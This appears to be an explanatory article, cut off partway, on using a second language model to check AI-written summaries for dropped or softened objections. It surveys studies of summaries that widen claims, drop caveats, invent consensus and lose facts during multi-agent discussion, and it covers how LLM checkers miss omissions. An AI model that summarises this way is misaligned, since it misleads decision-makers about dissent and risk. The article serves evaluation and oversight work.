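# Using a second model to check AI output for dropped or softened objections

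## What the checking model compares, and the terms used

Large language models now write many of the summaries that people read in place of meeting minutes, sets of reviews or recordings of medical consultations. Any summary leaves out most of its source. This does harm when the missing or weakened part is an objection, because the reader often has to make a decision and can't tell from the summary that someone objected, or how strongly. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found, in a case study on two deliberation questions, that every model tested represented minority opinions less well than other opinions.

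One remedy for dropped or softened objections is to have a second model compare the summary with the original text and report them. The original text is the source, which may be minutes, reviews, a transcript or a paper. The writer is the model that turns the source into the output, which may be a summary, a report or a synthesis. The checker can be the same model as the writer, but it runs as a separate call, which receives both the source and the output and returns flags. Each flag should point to a passage in the source and say how the output softened or dropped it. The flags go to a person, who corrects the output or lets it stand, or to a program that sends the output back to the writer.

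Researchers usually call a model that checks AI output an "LLM judge". Much of the measured evidence on judges and missing content comes from medicine, where AI scribes draft notes from recorded consultations. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave judges a transcript and a note and measured which faults they flagged. *One note in three* (2026), a companion audit of scribe products, gives the reason for automating this check, which is that scribes produce so many notes that clinicians struggle to review them properly before signing off. An objection is a statement in the source that counts against a claim, plan or conclusion, such as a caveat, a dissent or a condition for approval. Fox and colleagues instead removed clinical facts, such as an examination finding, so applying their results to objections is an inference, and sometimes a weak one.

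### An invented example

The running example is invented. A panel reviews the release of a customer-service model, and the minutes contain five objections. The writer produces this output: "The panel supported release. Members suggested broader language testing in future, noted that adversarial testing was brief, and thought the benefit estimate probably too high."

| | Objection in the minutes | What the output has | Result |
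|---|---|---|---|
| A | The team ran refusal tests only in English, and the member will not approve release until it tests other languages | "suggested broader language testing in future" | Softened |
| B | Errors rose from 4% to 9% on long tasks | Nothing | Dropped |
| C | Three days of adversarial testing cannot support "no serious problems" | "noted that adversarial testing was brief" | Softened |
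| D | The benefit estimate is probably too high | "thought the benefit estimate probably too high" | Kept |
| E | The chart colours are hard to read | Nothing | Fairly left out |

(Refusal tests measure whether a model declines requests it ought to decline. In adversarial testing, people try to provoke the model into misbehaving.)

The output is fluent and includes some criticism, and a manager who read only this would probably go ahead with the release. It does not show that one member is withholding approval, or that the error rate more than doubles on long tasks.

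A dropped objection is in the source but nowhere in the output. A softened objection appears in the output with less force, certainty, scope or consequence than in the source.

### What makes the check adversarial

"Adversarial" has a second, unrelated sense here. It means that whoever sets up the check tells the checker to find faults and gives it no part in the writer's task. Including an awkward dissent makes it harder for the writer to be brief and readable, requirements that don't apply to the checker.

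This only works if the checker sees the source itself. *ARIS* (Yang, Li and Li, 2026) describes an open-source system for automated machine-learning research in which one model does the work and a second, preferably from another model family, looks for weaknesses in it. The working model gives the reviewer only file paths and a review objective, and the reviewer opens the files directly. If the working model summarised its work first, the reviewer would be assessing that model's framing. The same holds for the panel. If the writer first reduced the minutes to "key points" and lost objection B, a checker that received the key points instead of the minutes would find nothing wrong.

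A model labelled a critic can still drop an objection. In *Adversarial Review*, a protocol for checking program code, Qiu and Gill (2026) had a reviewer model inspect the code and a critic model challenge the review. In one case the critic raised a real concern, but gave in after the reviewer rebutted it without citing any code. The bug was left out of the final review because the protocol pushed both models toward agreement.

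### A diff of meaning

Programmers have compared files since the 1970s with a tool called diff. It finds the longest sequence of lines that appear in the same order in both files, even if they aren't adjacent, and reports every other line as deleted or added. This works well for two drafts of the same text. But the panel's minutes and the output share no lines, so diff would report all of the minutes as deleted and the output's three lines as added. That report would be accurate, but it wouldn't show whether the output had dropped or softened an objection.

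A line-by-line comparison can find an omission only if the remaining text is unchanged. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) removed whole lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, a task that an ordinary diff program would solve. Summaries reword their source, so that method doesn't work on them, and looking for shared words barely helps. In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) built 80 pairs of meeting summaries in which one summary covered a given fact and the other omitted it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, exact matching scored 0.512 at telling the two apart, and a measure of how many of the fact's words appeared in the summary scored 0.609. The facts included 24 qualifications, which are about the closest the set comes to objections.

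A diff here means a comparison of meaning. For each statement in the source, the checker must determine whether the output conveys it, and how strongly. For example, "Suggested broader language testing in future" shares the words "language" and "testing" with objection A but doesn't convey its point.

There are two ways to ask for that comparison. An open check is a single question about the whole output, such as whether anything important is missing. In an item-by-item check, the model works from a list of source items, here A to E, and marks each one as present, partly present or absent in the output.

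### Omission and commission

An omission leaves source content out of the output, while a commission adds or alters content. Fox and colleagues open with an example of commission in which two of three commercial scribes wrote up physical examinations for consultations held by telephone.

To find a commission, the checker looks in the source for support for each sentence of the output. To find an omission, it must start from the source, because the missing material isn't in the output. Karkehabadi and colleagues point out that a summary can leave out the condition that mattered even when the source supports everything it says. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, goes further, arguing that a lawyer can look up a fabricated citation but can discover a missing authority only by redoing the work that the tool was meant to do. That claim about legal drafting is too strong for summaries,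 because a missing authority could be anywhere in the case law, whereas the minutes are a finite text that the checker already has. In both cases, though, studying the output alone won't reveal what is missing, such as objection B.

Softening can involve both omission and alteration. In objection A, the writer removed "will not approve release until", which is an omission, and added "suggested", which is an alteration. A checker that only looks for support may well accept this, because a member who demands more language testing has also, in a weak sense, suggested it.

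Fox and colleagues distinguish complete removals from two kinds of partial loss. In cases with a fragment trace, a piece of the statement or its immediate neighbour survives. In cases with a restatement trace, a second full mention of the fact survives elsewhere in the note. Objection C resembles a fragment trace because the brevity of the testing survives but the conclusion drawn from it does not. The parallel is loose, because their flawed notes with omissions differ from the sound ones only by deletion, whereas softening usually involves rewording too.

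### Kinds of loss

Deletion is the plainest kind, and objection B is the example.

A condition can turn into a suggestion, as in A. In the minutes, one member's approval depends on the tests. In the output, nothing depends on them, and "in future" moves them to some time after release. This would count as "changed meaning" in *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of errors in dialogue summaries. The category covers any altered word or phrase that changes what a speaker meant. A shift in force can also make a statement stronger. Fox and colleagues describe "hardened uncertainty", where a doctor's "i think you've got a little contusion" becomes a definite diagnosis. If the writer had dropped "probably" from objection D, the output would have overstated the objection, and a checker should flag that too.

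AI output can also omit who held an objection or replace a number with a vague word. Here, one member with a blocking position has become "members" who suggest things. "Three days" has become "brief", so the reader can no longer judge whether the testing was too short for the claim resting on it. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) treats this information as part of the record. It proposes a procedure for drafting the written principles that govern a national AI model, in which every minority text carries a note of who advanced it, on what grounds and at what stage. The same body would draft the majority and minority texts, because poor drafting is "a quiet way of losing an argument" that the record formally preserves, which is a fair description of what happened to C. However, the procedure is only a proposal, and it is too coarse for minutes. It reserves contested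 status for disagreements over values that belong to a whole constituency, which excludes objection A, held by one member, and objection B, a matter of fact.

Merging is harder to detect. If the output had read "Members raised some points about testing," that one sentence would stand in for A and C, and arguably B. A checker that searched by topic would count all of them as mentioned, even though a reader could not recover any of them from the sentence.

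Finally, the output can report an open objection as settled. For example, the panel member who raised A has not approved anything, yet the output begins "The panel supported release." This is a commission, because the writer has added a claim. It also makes the remaining points read as friendly advice from people who have already agreed. Beltoft and colleagues guard against this by marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined (deliberately left open), because they consider it more honest to record a disagreement than to imply an agreement that does not exist. A checker that only looks up each item from A to E could miss the invented consensus, so it also has to check the output's claims against the source.

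### Fair shortening

Objection E is also missing, but that omission is acceptable. How much a summary can fairly leave out is partly a matter of choice, and the choice greatly affects how many summaries fail. Ramnath and colleagues call incompleteness a grey area, unlike invented content, and they measured it by two standards on the same 192 summaries. They found that 73.4% failed when any missing detail counted as an error, and 29.7% failed when a summary only had to acknowledge each speaker's turn. A checker using the first standard would flag the chart colours every time, and people would soon stop reading its flags.

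Fox and colleagues accept that a concise note can leave facts out, and they grade each fact as critical, supporting or peripheral according to how much its loss would matter. In the panel example, A, B and C are critical because the decision to release depends on them, D is supporting, and E is peripheral. A workable test is whether the person acting on the output might plausibly decide differently if they knew about the missing item. The rest of the output also has to remain true after shortening. Even if A had been peripheral, the sentence about the panel's support would still misreport the member's position.

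Someone has to supply these grades. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and Seddighzadeh (2026) trained a detector on clinicians' past summaries so that it learned which facts clinicians tend to include. This method looks risky for objections, because if earlier minute-takers habitually left dissent out, the detector would learn that dissent is unimportant.

### Measuring a checker

Suppose an experimenter has 20 flawed outputs and 20 sound ones. The checker flags 12 of the flawed outputs, a detection rate of 60%, and 5 of the sound ones, a false-alarm rate of 25%. Neither rate means much alone, since a checker that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. Williams describes equivalent rates for people who review AI output, namely how often they catch incorrect output and how often they accept correct output. The second rate is 100% minus the false-alarm rate, or 75% in this example.

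False alarms make up a larger share of flags when most outputs are sound. If 20 of 100 outputs were flawed, the same checker would raise 12 correct flags and 20 wrong ones. Fox and colleagues call detection usable only if the false-alarm rate is 10% or lower and the detection rate exceeds it by more than chance would explain.

Paired discrimination is a less demanding test. The experimenter copies a sound output, adds one flaw to the copy, and has the checker score both. The measure is the share of pairs in which the flawed copy scores lower, with ties counted as half. If the flawed copy scores lower in 5 pairs out of 10, ties in 3 and scores higher in 2, the result is (5 + 1.5) / 10 = 0.65. A checker that passes everything ties on every pair and gets 0.5, the same as chance. AUROC, the scale used in the meeting-summary experiment, is similar but compares every flawed output with every sound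 one, whether or not they are a matched pair.

Fox and colleagues treat paired discrimination as an upper limit on how well a checker can perform in real use, where nobody has a sound version of the flawed summary to compare it with. For example, a checker might score the sound and flawed summaries of one meeting at 9.0 and 8.8, and those of another meeting at 6.0 and 5.8. Its paired discrimination is 1.0 because it scores the sound summary higher in both pairs. But any cut-off high enough to flag the flawed summary at 8.8 also flags the sound one at 6.0.

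All these figures count whole outputs, which suits the benchmark that Fox and colleagues built, where each flawed note contains a single planted error. The panel output has four faults: B is dropped, A and C are softened, and a consensus is invented. A checker that flags this output only for the wording of C has found one of the four faults but is credited with a full detection, and the manager still never learns about the errors on long tasks. For objections, it makes sense to count faults as well as outputs.

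## How objections are lost in summaries and discussions

A checker is worth building only if writers lose objections often enough to matter. Most of the evidence on this is indirect. Researchers have measured what happens to scientific caveats, minority opinions, legal arguments and clinical facts, which each overlap only partly with objections. None of these experiments measured how many of the objections in a source reached the output.

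### Scientific caveats

Many scientific caveats limit a finding to certain patients, doses or periods. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested whether ten models keep such limits in their summaries. They collected 4,300 summaries of abstracts from scientific and medical journals and 600 summaries of full medical articles. They coded the conclusions of every source and summary as restricted or generalised. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category of people or things without a quantifier, stated a result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

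One example involves the diabetes drug dulaglutide. The source reported that either of two once-weekly doses beat placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B summarized this as the drug being "an effective and safe treatment option" for blood sugar control in that group. The summary omitted the doses, the 26-week period and the lack of effect on body mass index.

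Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalised conclusion. When simply asked to summarise them, ChatGPT-4o produced 65 summaries with a generalised conclusion and LLaMA 3.3 70B produced 89. Peters and Chin-Yee report these differences as odds ratios of about 9 and 39, which sound more dramatic than the counts (89 is about four and a half times 20). Some of the shifts they counted also change the tense without dropping a caveat, as when a summary changes "did not result in significantly more" heartbeats of a certain kind to "does not significantly increase" them. Their figures therefore overstate the loss of caveats by an unknown amount.

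Shortening an article doesn't seem to require dropping its qualifications. For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries by medical experts from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for physicians. Generalised conclusions were not significantly more or less common in the experts' summaries than in the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries of the same articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. The comparison somewhat favours humans, because the experts were specialists writing for specialists, and a university press office might have done worse.

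A prompt telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion compared with the plain request. On the medical abstracts, the excess of generalised conclusions over the originals rose from 45 to 60 per 100 summaries for ChatGPT-4o and from 26 to 67 for DeepSeek, but fell from 11 to 4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The Claude models were in general the exception, but a weaker one than the paper's wording suggests. Peters and Chin-Yee report that Claude summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. That is a fair description of Claude 2, whose summaries contained 19 generalised conclusions, compared with 20 in the original medical abstracts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries contained 40, twice as many as the abstracts, and the difference narrowly missed the conventional threshold for significance (p = 0.064). Because the sample was only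 100, the lack of significance is poor evidence that these summaries were faithful.

All of these models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on the models of 2026. The closest study to a re-test looks at rewrites of single sentences. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models, including gpt-5.4-nano, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3.1, to paraphrase scientific findings and radiology sentences, rewrite the findings as news, or simplify the radiology sentences for patients. Another model, gpt-5.4-mini, then judged whether each original or its rewrite expressed more certainty, without being told which was which. It judged every pair twice, once in each order.

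On average, the models changed the certainty of the source in 30% (gpt-5.4-nano) to 49% (Llama 3.3 70B) of their rewrites. Most were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. Claude 4.5 Haiku changed the certainty of 48% of scientific findings when paraphrasing and 75% when writing news, so the protection seen in earlier Claude models did not carry over to this task. The shifts can also build up when text is rewritten repeatedly. Haiku had raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five, which matters wherever one model summarises another's summary.

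These figures depend on a noisy judgement, since human raters agreed only weakly about which of two sentences was more certain. The judge model matched their average opinion better than a typical single rater did, which gives more reason to trust the totals than any particular verdict. Several of the models are small, cheap ones, so the results may not hold for the strongest systems of 2026.

The two studies disagree about remedies. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer generalised conclusions at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model choose the likeliest next word almost every time. Belem and colleagues found that choosing words this way increased distortion, mostly by raising certainty. Their instructions to preserve certainty helped but did not remove the problem, whereas Peters and Chin-Yee's accuracy instruction backfired. The tasks and measures differ, so both studies could be right.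 Still, they give little reason to rely on a setting or a prompt instruction to fix the problem, which strengthens the case for checking the output separately.

A checker can restore only caveats that are in its source. *SciZoom* (2026), a benchmark built from machine-learning papers, compares abstracts from before and after language models came into wide use. It reports that hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. This is only a correlation, and academic style changes for other reasons too. But if models caused part of the fall, some sources lost caveats before anyone summarised them.

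### Minority opinions and critical reviews

Public consultations are closer to the panel in the running example, because many people speak and some disagree. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* covers 18 models that summarised such opinions. For the part on minorities, its researchers collected 1,000 written opinions on each of two questions, one about tariff policy and one about how AI has changed people's lives. A small model trained on human ratings then scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion.

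The researchers defined a minority in two ways. They first asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. Every model represented these minority opinions less well, with a gap of up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also used software to find opinions whose meaning was unusual compared with others of the same stance or topic. For these opinions, the gap averaged 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI, and it appeared in most models but not all. Group size doesn't explain the gap, because it shrank to between 0.001 and 0.002 when the researchers drew groups of the same size at random.

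These gaps are small on a scale from 0 to 1, but the best and worst of the 18 models were also only 0.05 to 0.1 apart on representativeness. On tariffs, holding a self-described minority opinion could therefore lower a person's representativeness score about as much as having a poor model write the summary. Average scores don't show how many opinions were left out or weakened, however, and the scoring model's agreement with human raters was moderate, with a correlation of about 0.48.

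Minority opinions also overlap only loosely with objections. One participant who self-identified as being in the minority wrote that more data was needed before judging the tariffs, which is a caveat. One of the unusual opinions came from someone who uses AI to help ferment kombucha, which has no bearing on anyone's decision. The self-described minority and the people with unusual opinions overlapped by less than 10%, yet both groups fared worse. This suggests that a view can fare worse either because it is rare or because of how its holder expresses it.

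Summaries of peer reviews bear more directly on objections, since much of a reviewer's job is finding fault. A meta-review summarizes several reviews to support a decision on whether to publish a paper. *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025) describes experiments that altered parts of the review record and examined the meta-reviews that models then wrote. The models relied heavily on the reviewers' overall numerical ratings, particularly strong rejections, and often neglected the details of the written reviews. If newer models do the same, a meta-review could lose a serious objection whenever the reviewer who raised it also gave a respectable score. The experiments did not count lost objections, so this is an inference from how the models weighed their inputs.

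### Arguments in long documents

Minutes and reports are often long, and the passages that matter may be a small part of them. In *ARC*, Elaraby and Litman (2026) studied this problem in 1,049 legal opinions and 40 computer-graphics articles, using eight open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Annotators had already marked the argumentative sentences in each source. In the legal opinions, these were issues (the questions before the court), reasons and conclusions, and they made up under 8% of the source text but two thirds of the human-written summaries.

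To score a summary, Elaraby and Litman break each important argument into short factual statements, and a judge model labels each statement as covered, missing or wrong. An argument's score is the share of its statements that the summary covers, and the summary's score is the average across arguments. In one case about a search warrant, the summary covered a third of the statements about the issue, a third of those about the reason and all of those about the conclusion, so it scored 0.56. It included the court's decision to uphold the warrant but left out that police were looking for weapons after an attempted robbery.

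The best model scored 0.73 on the full legal set, against 0.98 for the human summaries. The human score is partly a check that the measure works, so the comparison isn't a fair one. Depending on the model, 28% to 47% of the statements were missing from the legal summaries, while only 3% to 6% were wrong. The models were given a target length matched to the human summary, so they had about as much room. However, none of the three labels is for a statement that was kept but weakened, so a softened objection could be counted as covered.

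When summarizing legal opinions, the models drew mostly on the beginning and end of the source, and they tended to cover the important arguments less fully when those arguments came later on average. The correlations were weak, at about −0.14 to −0.21 on the full set, and there was no reliable relation for the scientific articles. The order of opinions also made no meaningful difference in the deliberation study. An objection raised in the middle of a long meeting may therefore be more likely to be lost than one raised at the start, but the evidence for this comes from court opinions and fairly small models.

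Of the legal roles, conclusions survived best and issues generally did worst. Conclusions still did best when Elaraby and Litman restricted the comparison to cases with most arguments near the beginning or end. The study had no category for dissent, so it can't show how well summaries preserve a dissenting judge's argument. It does suggest that a summary may keep the decision while losing much of the argument behind it, and in minutes the objections are usually part of that argument.

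How much a summary leaves out also depends on the type of case. In *Evaluating LLM summarisation in high-risk, public-sector contexts*, an undated page of continuing results, Rickman reports on six mostly small, older models that summarised sentencing remarks and offending histories. The summaries kept 93% of the key facts in shoplifting cases and 84% in terrorism cases. A different way of matching facts put the terrorism figure at 74%, so the result depends considerably on the scoring rule. These were facts about offenders and offences, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how often summaries keep objections.

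### Facts that disappear during discussion

In some systems, several models discuss a question before anyone writes a summary, and objections can disappear during the discussion. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked facts through such discussions of 710 moral disputes from Reddit and 1,044 issues from news articles, each with a yes-or-no question. A model split the background of each issue into atomic facts (short statements, each carrying one piece of information) and marked as critical those whose omission could change how someone interprets or judges the issue. Each participating model, or agent, received some of the facts and an initial position of yes or no. The agents then exchanged responses for three rounds.

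Retention compares the facts the agents held at the start with the facts in their responses in a given round. It is the number of facts in both sets divided by the number in at least one (the Jaccard index). At the system level, a fact counts as retained if any agent still mentions it. If the agents start with ten facts between them and their final responses contain six of those and no others, system-level retention is 6/10, or 0.6.

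Wan and colleagues also calculate retention for each agent, but those figures are easy to misread. Suppose an agent starts with four facts, keeps three and picks up three more from the others. Its starting and final sets share three of seven distinct facts, so its retention is 0.43, although it lost only one fact and ended with six. The system-level figures avoid this problem. The ranges below cover three arrangements, in which agents saw everyone's responses or received them through a tree or a chain.

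| Agents' model | Critical facts retained after three rounds, moral disputes | Critical facts retained after three rounds, news issues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 35–47% | 27–32% |
| Gemini 3 | 77–78% | 62–65% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 77–78% | 70–72% |

GPT-4.1 lost more than 70% of the critical facts on news issues in two of the three arrangements, while Qwen 3.5 never lost more than about 30%. GPT-4.1 is the oldest of the three models, so the problem may be shrinking. But the comparison includes only one model from each family, so differences other than age could explain the gap.

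Discussion caused much of the loss. GPT-4.1 agents lost 19.2% of the critical facts when they went through three rounds on the news issues without interacting, compared with 67.8% when every agent saw every response. The surviving facts were also more abstract than the lost ones, averaging 2.73 against 2.33 on a five-point scale. That difference is small, but it fits what happened to objection C in the invented panel, where "three days" of testing became "brief".

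The agents also moved toward agreement, and the facts they still mentioned could be misleading even when true. GPT-5 judged that the facts remaining anywhere in the system after three rounds supported a misleading account of the issue in 64.5% of the moral disputes and 58.4% of the news issues.

These losses are from the agents' latest responses. A checker could still recover a fact from the transcript if it was stated in the first round and never repeated, but comparing texts cannot recover dissent that an agent never voiced. The study tracked facts, some of which would have supported an objection, but it did not separate those from facts that supported the consensus.

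### Omissions in clinical notes

Researchers have audited clinical notes more than most kinds of AI summary, but their findings differ on the share of errors that are omissions. *One note in three* reviews the earlier audits. Biro and colleagues had residents read scripted consultations into two commercial scribes, and omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. Anderson and colleagues tested five products on 14 simulated consultations and found a share of 76%. Kernberg and colleagues gave transcripts to ChatGPT-4 instead of testing a commercial scribe and found 86%.

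The August 2026 census in *One note in three* arrived at 23.1%. It ran 142 consultations through three deployed products and obtained 565 notes. A model searched the notes for errors and proposed 13,678 candidates, of which 5,898 passed a filter for importance. Two models from different families then tried to refute each remaining candidate, with instructions to reject any they could defensibly reject, and a third model decided the cases where they disagreed. The 618 candidates that survived were in 31.3% of the notes.

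Products may have improved between the audits, but the census shows that the standard of review alone could explain the disagreement. Given the same evidence, the same model confirmed 9.3% of a sample of candidates under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. An omission is easy to defend as fair shortening, so a strict reviewer probably rejects more omissions than inventions. The choice of denominator also matters. In a study by Taylor and colleagues, physicians assessed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and reported accidental omissions in 18% of them. The census found omissions in a similar share of notes, 15.4%.

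A physician author upheld 20 of 21 confirmed findings in a blind review, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in another sample. The physician author also judged nine rejected candidates to be genuine failures, so the strict count leaves out some errors. The percentages are of little direct use for minutes or reviews, because a consultation has few of the features of a dispute. In one consultation, though, the clinician explicitly retracted a treatment and two of the products recorded it as care the patient had received, which is close to a lost objection.

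### Which objections are most at risk

The evidence of loss is strongest for objections that limit a favourable conclusion, since both summarising and rewriting tend to widen claims and make them sound more certain. In the panel example, that would mean keeping the claim of "no serious problems" but dropping the remark that three days of testing can't support it. The same tendency could exaggerate an objection that is itself hedged, for example if objection D lost its "probably".

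Specific details are the next most likely to be lost, followed by the reasoning behind a decision. An objection that consists of a number or a comparison, such as errors rising from 4% to 9% on long tasks, is probably more likely to be lost than a general worry about reliability. Views held by few people are also at somewhat greater risk, though the measured gap is small. In the discussion experiments, critical facts were kept more often than facts in general, which is slightly encouraging for serious objections. Conditions for approval were not measured separately in these studies, so it is unknown how often "not until" becomes "in future".

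The causes are mostly conjecture. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that human raters reward confident, broadly applicable answers during training, and that models learn to supply them. That is plausible, but their experiment didn't vary the training. They also compare the accuracy prompt's failure to the way people think about something more when they try not to, but stress that this explanation is untested. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved under the same prompt, which counts against any general effect of that kind. *Generics in science communication* (2026) also raises the possibility that developers who train models to trust scientific sources unintentionally make them too accepting of scientific claims.

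The effect of genre has better support, because Belem and colleagues gave the same findings to the same models under two instructions. The models changed the certainty of findings more often when asked for a news story than when asked for a paraphrase, and the difference was largest for Claude 4.5 Haiku, at 26.7 percentage points. Haiku and Gemini 3.1 adopted phrases typical of science journalism and stronger verbs such as "discovered". Shorter output may explain part of the shift, since shortening a text often removes hedges.

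For discussions, the experiment without interaction is good evidence that exchanging responses destroys information, but it doesn't show how. Pressure to agree is an obvious possible cause. Wan and colleagues tested a closely related explanation by telling agents to be stubborn. The agents held their opposing positions much longer but kept only about as many facts as before.

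## Why asking a model what is missing works poorly

Experiments give little reason to rely on an open check, which asks a model whether anything important is missing. Models that are good at detecting added or altered content are much worse at detecting missing content. An open check is the obvious design for a checker, and it needs only one call and a short prompt. For the panel, it should name objection B.

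### Missing lines

AbsenceBench is close to the simplest version of the task. Fu and colleagues gave a model a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked it to list the missing lines. The copy was otherwise identical, so each task had one right answer and the model didn't have to decide what was important. The 4,302 tasks used poems of 100 to 1,000 lines, generated number sequences, and pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from the code-hosting site GitHub. The document and copy together averaged about 5,000 tokens, or a few thousand words, which is short for these models.

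The score was F1, which penalises both missed lines and wrongly listed ones. It is twice the number of correctly listed lines, divided by the sum of the lines listed and the lines missing. If ten lines are missing and a model lists twelve, eight of them correct, its F1 is 16/22, or 73%.

The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking mode on, averaged 71.2%. It scored 95.4% on number sequences and 87.3% on poems but only 30.9% on pull requests, where no model scored above 40.0%. GPT-4.1 averaged 49.3% and GPT-4o 42.0%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a current model would do.

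Three models tested by Fu and colleagues were much better at finding inserted lines than at identifying removed ones. The researchers added lines of Harry Potter text to poems and pull requests, about as often as they had removed lines in the earlier test, and asked the models to find them. All three scored close to 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the pull requests. Their scores on omissions were 56.9% lower on average. Some of that difference probably comes from the choice of insertions. A line of Harry Potter in a program stands out even to a reader who never sees the original, while text with a line removed may look normal.

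Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models relate one part of a text to another. At each position, the model forms a query, compares it with keys from other positions, and draws information from the ones that match. A removed line has no key in the edited copy, so queries can't match it. When they put a marker in each gap, scores rose by 35.7% on average. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish it, because the markers also showed how many lines were missing and where, which would help under almost any explanation. A checker can't add such markers because, as Fox and colleagues point out, anyone who knew where to put them would already have found the omissions.

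Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, at least in the poems and number sequences. Fu and colleagues think this is because a model that has started copying out a run of missing lines can keep going, whereas isolated gaps keep interrupting it. This result may not apply to finding one dropped objection in a summary. A summary leaves out nearly every line of its source, and the hard part is telling which omissions matter, which AbsenceBench didn't test.

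### Missing facts in clinical notes

The benchmark that Fox and colleagues published in August 2026 is closer to a real check, because a clinical note rewords and shortens the consultation it records. They first considered using public collections that pair transcripts with notes written by clinicians. A model-run audit of 98 such notes found material discrepancies with the transcript in every one, with an average of 7 to 11 per note. No person confirmed these discrepancies, so some may be false positives, but the notes were still too unreliable to serve as an answer key.

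The researchers built the key from the transcripts instead. A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note. Three further model calls reviewed the list for unsupported items, trivia and information from outside the transcript. The researchers then used the list to repair the note, which became the sound version. To make a flawed version, they removed, added or altered one fact. Models from two families checked the removals, and the researchers discarded any that failed.

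Removing a fact completely was difficult. Only 71 of 126 attempts passed the check, and the others failed mostly because the fact remained somewhere else or the note no longer read naturally. About a third of the facts in the sound notes appeared in more than one place. The same is probably true of minutes, where a serious objection may appear in both the discussion and the list of actions.

The result was 500 pairs, each with a single error. Fox and colleagues evaluated checkers on 495 of them, 293 with an omission and 202 with a commission. Their eight open-check designs varied in three ways. The prompt asked either only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether the note was complete. The checker either answered pass or fail or gave a score from 0 to 10. It ran either once or eight times with the answers combined.

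| Asked about | Answer | Runs | Paired discrimination, commissions | Paired discrimination, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Sound notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Pass/fail | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | Pass/fail | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
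| Support and completeness | Pass/fail | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Pass/fail | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Paired discrimination ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on commissions and from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The low end of the omission range slightly understates the open check's performance, because four of the eight designs never asked about missing content. As expected, a checker told to look only for unsupported claims does no better than chance on omissions. The four designs that did ask about missing content scored between 0.54 and 0.63, which is still poor.

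At the single-note rates, if 20 of 100 outputs have an omission, the best pass/fail design would raise about 8 correct flags and 26 wrong ones, and the best scored design about 2 correct and 5 wrong. Roughly a quarter of the flags from either design would be right, compared with a fifth if outputs were flagged at random. Changing the cut-off for a flag doesn't help, because the scores of sound and flawed notes overlap almost completely.

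Omissions were easier to detect when less of the fact remained. With the best design, paired discrimination was 0.690 when the fact was completely gone, 0.607 when a fragment survived and 0.526 when the note still stated the fact in full elsewhere. It was also higher for critical facts (0.683) than for peripheral ones (0.568). An important objection that is completely gone, like B, is therefore the easiest kind to catch, and C would be harder because a fragment of it survives.

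Fox and colleagues work for Composo, which builds commercial evaluation tools, and one of the checkers they tested comes from its production system. They have released their prompts and the judgements on the benchmark. No independent clinicians have confirmed that omitting the removed facts counts as a documentation failure. But physicians had labelled the errors in some of the clinical texts used to test for commissions, and on those texts the best of the eight designs reached a paired discrimination of 0.827.

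All eight designs used the same GPT-family model, with no reasoning before the answer. Adding a reasoning budget or switching to a different model family improved some of the figures, but neither removed the asymmetry.

The best design also looked better on real notes than on the benchmark. Among 261 notes from commercial scribes, it flagged 29.9% of those with a verified omission and 9.8% of those an earlier audit had confirmed to be free of errors. That is usable detection by the standard Fox and colleagues set. However, a real note with one omission may well have other faults, and this design returns only a score. It could have marked many of these notes down for an invented finding and missed the omission.

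These figures may not apply to objections, which could be easier or harder to detect when missing. A member's refusal to approve a release probably takes up more of the minutes than one examination finding takes up of a consultation, which should make its loss easier to notice. But a model knows roughly what belongs in a clinical note, such as allergies and doses, so it has some idea of where to look for gaps. The form of a meeting summary gives the model no reason to expect a complaint about errors on long tasks.

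### Remedies that did not work

Fox and colleagues tried five kinds of improvement to the open check. Most changed how readily the checker raised a flag but did little to help it tell flawed notes from sound ones.

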